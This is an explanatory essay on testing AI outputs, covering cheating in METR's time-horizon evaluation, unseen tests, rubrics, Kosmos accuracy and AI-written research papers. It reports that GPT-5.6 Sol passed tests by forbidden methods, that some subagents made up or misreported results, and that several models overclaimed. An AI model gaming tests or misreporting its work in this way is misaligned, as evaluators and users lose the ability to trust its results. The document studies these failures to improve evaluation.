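Some outputs pass by a method the task forbids. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this often enough to make its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

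| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Someone who could decide how to count cheating after seeing these figures could make the model look more than 20 times as capable. METR's standard rule, which predates this evaluation, counts cheating as failure. That is the right default for deciding whether to rely on an output, because passing a test by a forbidden method doesn't show that a program does the job.

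As a measure of ability, though, 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A rule fixed in advance stops evaluators from choosing whichever treatment suits them after seeing the results, but it can't recover the information lost to cheating, and it works only if the cheating is detected.

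For a single output, the failure condition should list the forbidden methods and specify that a pass using any of them counts as a failure. It should also specify how to handle a run when nobody can tell which method the system used. Escalating the run to a person would be better than excluding it, because excluding doubtful runs may remove mostly hard cases.

### Keeping a pass informative

Unseen tests seem the best remedy. In the example at the start, 17% of accepted programs were correct. If those programs also had to pass a new set of tests with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first set's, 80% of those that passed both would be correct. The new tests should check something different, such as how the features work together, to avoid missing the same faults.

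A hidden test loses some of its value once the system receives the result. If a user reports each failure and asks for another repair, the hidden tests become part of the feedback, even if she never shows them. Ahmed and colleagues' results with pass-or-fail feedback suggest that withholding the details isn't enough. She needs fresh tests after each repair, or at least a final set that she uses only once and never to guide repairs.

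Fresh tests take little effort when software can generate new inputs for a general rule, as in property-based testing. New inputs can expose a program that works only on the old ones. But they don't help if the rule is wrong or incomplete, as with the sorting rule that checked only the order of the numbers. For a research report, someone would have to find new claims to check or new sources to compare, which takes much longer.

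A limit on attempts is easier to apply. If the system makes *N* attempts without adapting them to the test, the chance of accepting a wrong output is at most *N* × *f*, even if the attempts aren't independent. With *f* = 0.05, someone willing to accept a 10% chance can allow two attempts. This limit doesn't protect a user who lets the system repair its output, because *f* may be much higher in later rounds.

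The user can also make the test stricter as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches were scored by an AI verifier. With only one patch per task, rejecting those that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this rejected some correct patches and left nothing to replace them. Using no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more worked better. But this comparison treats returning nothing as no better than returning a wrong patch. A user for whom a wrong patch is much worse than no patch might still want a threshold for a single attempt.

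Reporting the number of attempts doesn't make an output more reliable, but it helps readers judge a pass, since a pass on the first attempt otherwise looks identical to one on the sixtieth. The count should include discarded outputs, repairs and any changes to the tests. İşcan's study, for example, shows that there were 26 methods, so readers can hold a success to a stricter standard. A common correction for that many comparisons lowers the *p*-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0019. The gain from recovering badly presented programs had a *p*-value of 0.00024, which is still below the threshold. The e-values that POPPER uses allow for repeated testing of a claim, but no statistical method can correct for unrecorded attempts.

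## What can be tested in open-ended work?

People can test many parts of open-ended work, but rarely the whole. Work is open-ended when it has no complete specification, when people disagree about what a good result would be, or when the outcome that would settle the question comes after the decision. Nobody can list everything a research report on flood defences should cover until they have studied the subject. A board that asks for advice about entering a new market won't know how sales will go until the company has entered it.

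Exploratory science can have all of these problems at once. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), people often can't immediately judge whether its outcomes are correct, novel or significant. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database, and one of them found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anyone with the database can check that the pattern is there. The company's chief executive suspects the system will be useful for editing genes, but nobody can tell yet because Anthropic's researchers haven't determined what it does.

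The novelty of the finding was also hard to test. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system. Both statements can be true, and if they are, a literature search would not have contradicted the claim of discovery.

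### One recommendation in five parts

Suppose a city council asks an AI system how to get more young people onto buses, and it recommends free travel for under-19s. The argument is that under-19s made 2.4 million trips last year at an average fare of £1.10, so free travel would cost £2.64 million a year. The rest of the argument is that teenagers' trips rose by 30% in a neighbouring city because it abolished their fares, that the same would happen in the council's city within two years, and that the benefit to families is worth the money.

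| Part | Failure condition | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: 2.4 million trips at £1.10 | The ticketing records differ by more than 2% | Whether last year was typical |
| Calculation: the cost is £2.64 million | Multiplying the two figures gives another total | Costs outside the sum, such as extra buses |
| Causal claim: free fares caused the 30% rise next door | Teenagers' trips rose by at least 20% in similar cities that kept their fares | Whether something else changed next door in the same year |
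| Forecast: trips here will rise by 30% within two years | Two years after the change, trips have risen by less than 20% | Everything, until after the decision |
| Value judgement: the benefit is worth the money | The same report rejects a scheme that would help families as much for less | Whether helping families should come first |

The conditions get weaker further down the table. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but testing the causal claim requires choosing comparison cities, and a different choice might change the verdict. No observation can show that a value judgement is false, so the council can only test whether the judgement contradicts something else in the report or a priority the council has already adopted.

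The recommendation could still be bad even if all five parts pass. If trips by under-19s rise by 30% to 3.12 million, the extra 720,000 may not fit on the existing buses. The report should have used the forecast to work out the cost, although neither is wrong. As with omissions from a source, a council officer could find the gap by listing beforehand what the report should cover, such as the price of more buses or what else £2.64 million could buy.

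Framing is harder to test. The council could ask the same AI system whether teenagers should travel free and, separately, whether they should go on paying fares. If it recommends free travel in one answer and fares in the other, the wording determined the recommendation. But consistent answers wouldn't rule out a bad frame, because both questions compare free travel with the present fares. A better question might be whether spending the same money on more frequent buses would attract more teenagers.

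Omissions are easier to measure when experts have already answered the question. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a benchmark, SciConBench, that splits an AI system's conclusion and an expert's into single facts. It measures how many of the AI system's facts the expert's conclusion supports, and how many of the expert's key facts the AI system covered. The F1 score combines these two measures and equals 1 only if both are perfect. In the original study the best agent scored 0.337, according to Princeton University. The council has no expert answer to compare against, and it wouldn't need the AI system if it had one.

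### What experts found in Kosmos's reports

In reports from Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, interpretations were much less accurate than analyses. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. It runs for up to 12 hours, writing code and reading papers, then writes reports in which each statement cites an analysis or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who developed the system, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to judge each one.

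The reviewers couldn't see the code or papers behind a statement. They checked data analyses by analysing the dataset themselves, and claims about the literature by searching for publications. For interpretations, they judged whether each was a reasonable inference from a summary of the context. Reviewers could at first answer "unsure". If they were unsure because the statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

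| Type of statement | Supported | Counts that fit the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

If there were only 19 interpretations, as the percentages imply, the true share could be from about 35% to 80%. But the gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably real.

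One failed interpretation concerned mice that researchers had cooled to protect their brains. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had received the same treatment but stayed warm. Kosmos interpreted this difference as an adaptation that could help membranes work in the cold. The reviewer objected that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not preserve anything. The reviewer marked the interpretation "refuted" but ended the explanation by noting that there wasn't enough information. So the 42% of interpretations that failed include some that nobody showed to be false.

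In another way the 57.9% is too high, because the reviewers had to assume the context was correct. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. The discovery narratives in Kosmos's reports contain about 25 claims each, so at the overall accuracy rate a reader should expect about five to be wrong.

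Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did badly at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also acknowledge that the accuracy figures don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to something new, so a report could score 100% and still be pointless.

A later outside check covered only three hypotheses. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) had Kosmos propose hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, then compared each one with results from random sets of genes. They classed one result as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. For the result classed as false, 75.6% of random gene sets predicted the cells' response at least as strongly as the genes Kosmos had picked. "False" seems too strong, because the data covered only four cell types, too few to rule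 out a real link.

Their success is also less certain because Nusrat and Nusrat, as they acknowledge, used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. A gene called CDO1 predicted part of the response better than 99.6% of random genes did, but a coincidence in the shared data would show up in both analyses.

Newer models also tend to claim too much. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models real requests from users of a scientific AI service. Every model scored lower for scientific accuracy than for communication, with averages of 6.22 and 7.33. The most common fault was overclaiming, which appeared in 31.4% of assessments.

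### Why the authors rejected two AI-written papers

The most careful test of a whole piece of open-ended work compared AI agents with researchers who had just answered the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was whether developers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

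Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the paper on tables got 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Some subagents made up or misreported results, but the main agents caught all five known cases. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

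The reviewers objected to the agents' choices and conclusions. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He also thought the detector the agent recommended instead largely repeated published work. In the other paper, the five traits looked hand-picked, and the main measure was close to circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of such text. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, also couldn't see what practical or scientific problem the approach solved.

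Both agents began with ideas that resembled the authors' own but dropped the ambitious ones after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents also received warnings from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed the decisive ones in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The check worked, but nobody had specified what should happen if a paper kept failing, and the agents had no option to abstain from submitting one.

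Those AI reviews may be less impressive than they sound. Neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the experiment can't show whether the reviewing model would have recognised a good paper.

The study has other limits. It covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but there are now models stronger than both of those tested, and it would be risky to assume either that they fail in the same way or that they don't.

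### What a list of criteria can and can't settle

Expert reviewers often disagree about whether a piece of work is good. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. One remedy is a *rubric*, a list of criteria written before grading starts.

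*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives some idea of how well rubrics capture expert judgment. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed on the better report 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. The researchers then trained a model on these preferences to write a rubric for each question. The rubrics matched the experts' preferences in 65.7% of new cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

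So the criteria failed to match the experts' preference about a third of the time. The researchers attribute most of this to pairs too close to call, and treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling. It isn't a strict ceiling, because a rubric that always matched the majority of the three experts would agree with any one of them about 85% of the time. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from things the experts noticed and the criteria left out.

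People agree far more on whether a report meets one written criterion than on which report is better overall. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), pairs of annotators with PhD-level training judged whether research reports satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion, for 3,695 combinations of report and criterion. Their agreement was 0.841 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the experts who chose between whole reports was 0.428 on a similar scale. The studies used different reports and labels, so the gap between these scores is only a rough guide.

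Writing criteria down doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and their agreement was only 0.198 on another measure of this kind. They agreed least about content, including the motivation and the methodology. Graders would probably have the same difficulty with an AI system's proposal. They can agree much more easily on whether a report gives a figure for 2025 than on whether it used a suitable method. Someone who keeps only the criteria on which graders agree may therefore drop the ones that matter most.

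*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, includes a criterion about whether a report specifies its scope and limitations. Both rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study would probably have met it, because both reviewers thought the limitations were adequately addressed, and Nguyen praised this part of the paper he gave the lowest possible score. A rubric that awards points for each criterion would give the papers credit for disclosing their limitations but would not show that those limitations were fatal.

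A grader can reduce this risk by giving a separate overall verdict. In *CompareDR* (2026), three people reviewed each proposed criterion and decided whether to keep, change or remove it. Human judges also compared two reports on five qualities and chose the better one overall. If a report wins on the individual qualities but loses overall, the list of qualities is probably missing something. It also helps to make some criteria decisive, so that points elsewhere can't make up for failing them.

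### Is testing the parts enough?

Some researchers try to make open-ended work reliable by tying every part of it to evidence. Google Research's *Science One Framework*, for example, describes a system that writes research papers and checks that each claim matches its source. A separate audit compares the score a paper reports with the score from an independent rerun. On this view, testing the facts, calculations and citations recovers most of the assurance that a complete specification would have given.

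The Kosmos results give this view some support. By the counts in the table, 13 of the 21 statements that failed were data analyses or claims about the literature, which a reviewer can check one at a time. The other eight were interpretations, and reviewers found them by reading each one beside its context. So an inference can also be a part that is checked separately, as long as someone writes it down. For example, anyone who reads "These signals failed, so every signal will fail" by itself can see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

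The opposing view is that the important errors lie in how the parts fit together. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had reproducible results, and the reviewers rejected them for their choice of data, their conclusions and their lack of a useful contribution. Conflicts between parts are also hard to find by inspection. A narrative with 25 claims has 300 pairs of claims that might conflict, and 2,300 groups of three. In the bus example, an officer who checked the cost and the forecast separately would have passed both.

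Testing the parts seems worthwhile for any report that someone will act on, because it takes little effort and removes many errors. But the opposing view seems right that a list of tested claims doesn't show which of them the conclusion depends on, or what a better piece of work would have contained. Nguyen and Africa could see both because they had spent months on the same questions. A council officer may not have access to such an expert, and another model reviewing the report may give the decisive fault no more weight than a formatting error.

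She can still run one test of how the parts combine, by changing a finding and asking for the recommendation again. Suppose she tells the AI system that teenagers' trips in the neighbouring city rose by 3% instead of 30%. If it recommends free travel as strongly as before, the 30% was not a reason for the recommendation, however prominent it was in the report. If the recommendation changes, the finding mattered, although the system may have given it too much or too little weight.

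### Relying on an output in stages

When people can get the deciding evidence only by acting, they can act on a small scale first and treat the result as the test. The council could make travel free in one of ten equal districts for six months, at a cost of about £132,000 in lost fares, and decide beforehand what result would end the scheme. For example, it might end the scheme unless trips in that district rise by at least 15 percentage points more than in the rest of the city.

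How much this proves depends on how much bus use varies for other reasons, such as a new school. Suppose these make the change in one district differ from the rest of the city's with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A pilot in one district then passes 77% of the time if free travel adds 30% to bus use, and 23% of the time if it adds nothing. With four districts that vary independently, the pilot passes 93% and 7% of the time, respectively. The larger pilot loses £528,000 in fares, a fifth of the cost of a full year's scheme, but it gives much better evidence.

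A pilot that is too small can also lead people to abandon a good scheme. The agents did roughly this when they dropped their own best ideas after small experiments.

Some effects don't appear in a small or short trial. One district's teenagers may fit on the existing buses even if the whole city's would not, and a family is unlikely to sell its second car because of a six-month offer. Ending a trial can also cause resentment, since parents may mind losing free travel for their children more than they would have minded never getting it. Some decisions, such as closing a hospital, can't be tried first because the council couldn't reassemble the staff afterwards. It could instead ask for forecasts that come due before the final commitment, such as how many nurses will apply for transfers in the first month, and stop if they turn out badly wrong. This tests only the part of the reasoning behind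 the advice that produces early forecasts.

Exploratory science suits this approach better, because scientists usually test an idea before building on it. Nusrat and Nusrat treat Kosmos's outputs as preliminary hypotheses, and recommend setting a threshold for each and classifying it as supported, refuted or inconclusive. A biologist can spend a few weeks testing whether Claude's enzyme system edits genes without first believing that it does. Investors who act before anyone has done the experiment have less protection. Scripps News reported that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic's announcement.

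Later observations test only the outputs that people act on. Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, has announced an agreement for Kosmos to inform critical research and development decisions at the drug company Pfizer. If such a system recommends a compound that then fails in the laboratory, the scientists learn that the recommendation was wrong. If the system advises against a compound and they drop it, they may never find out that it would have worked. The recorded success rate could therefore be high even while the system rejects good compounds. To measure that error, the scientists would have to test a random sample of the rejected compounds.
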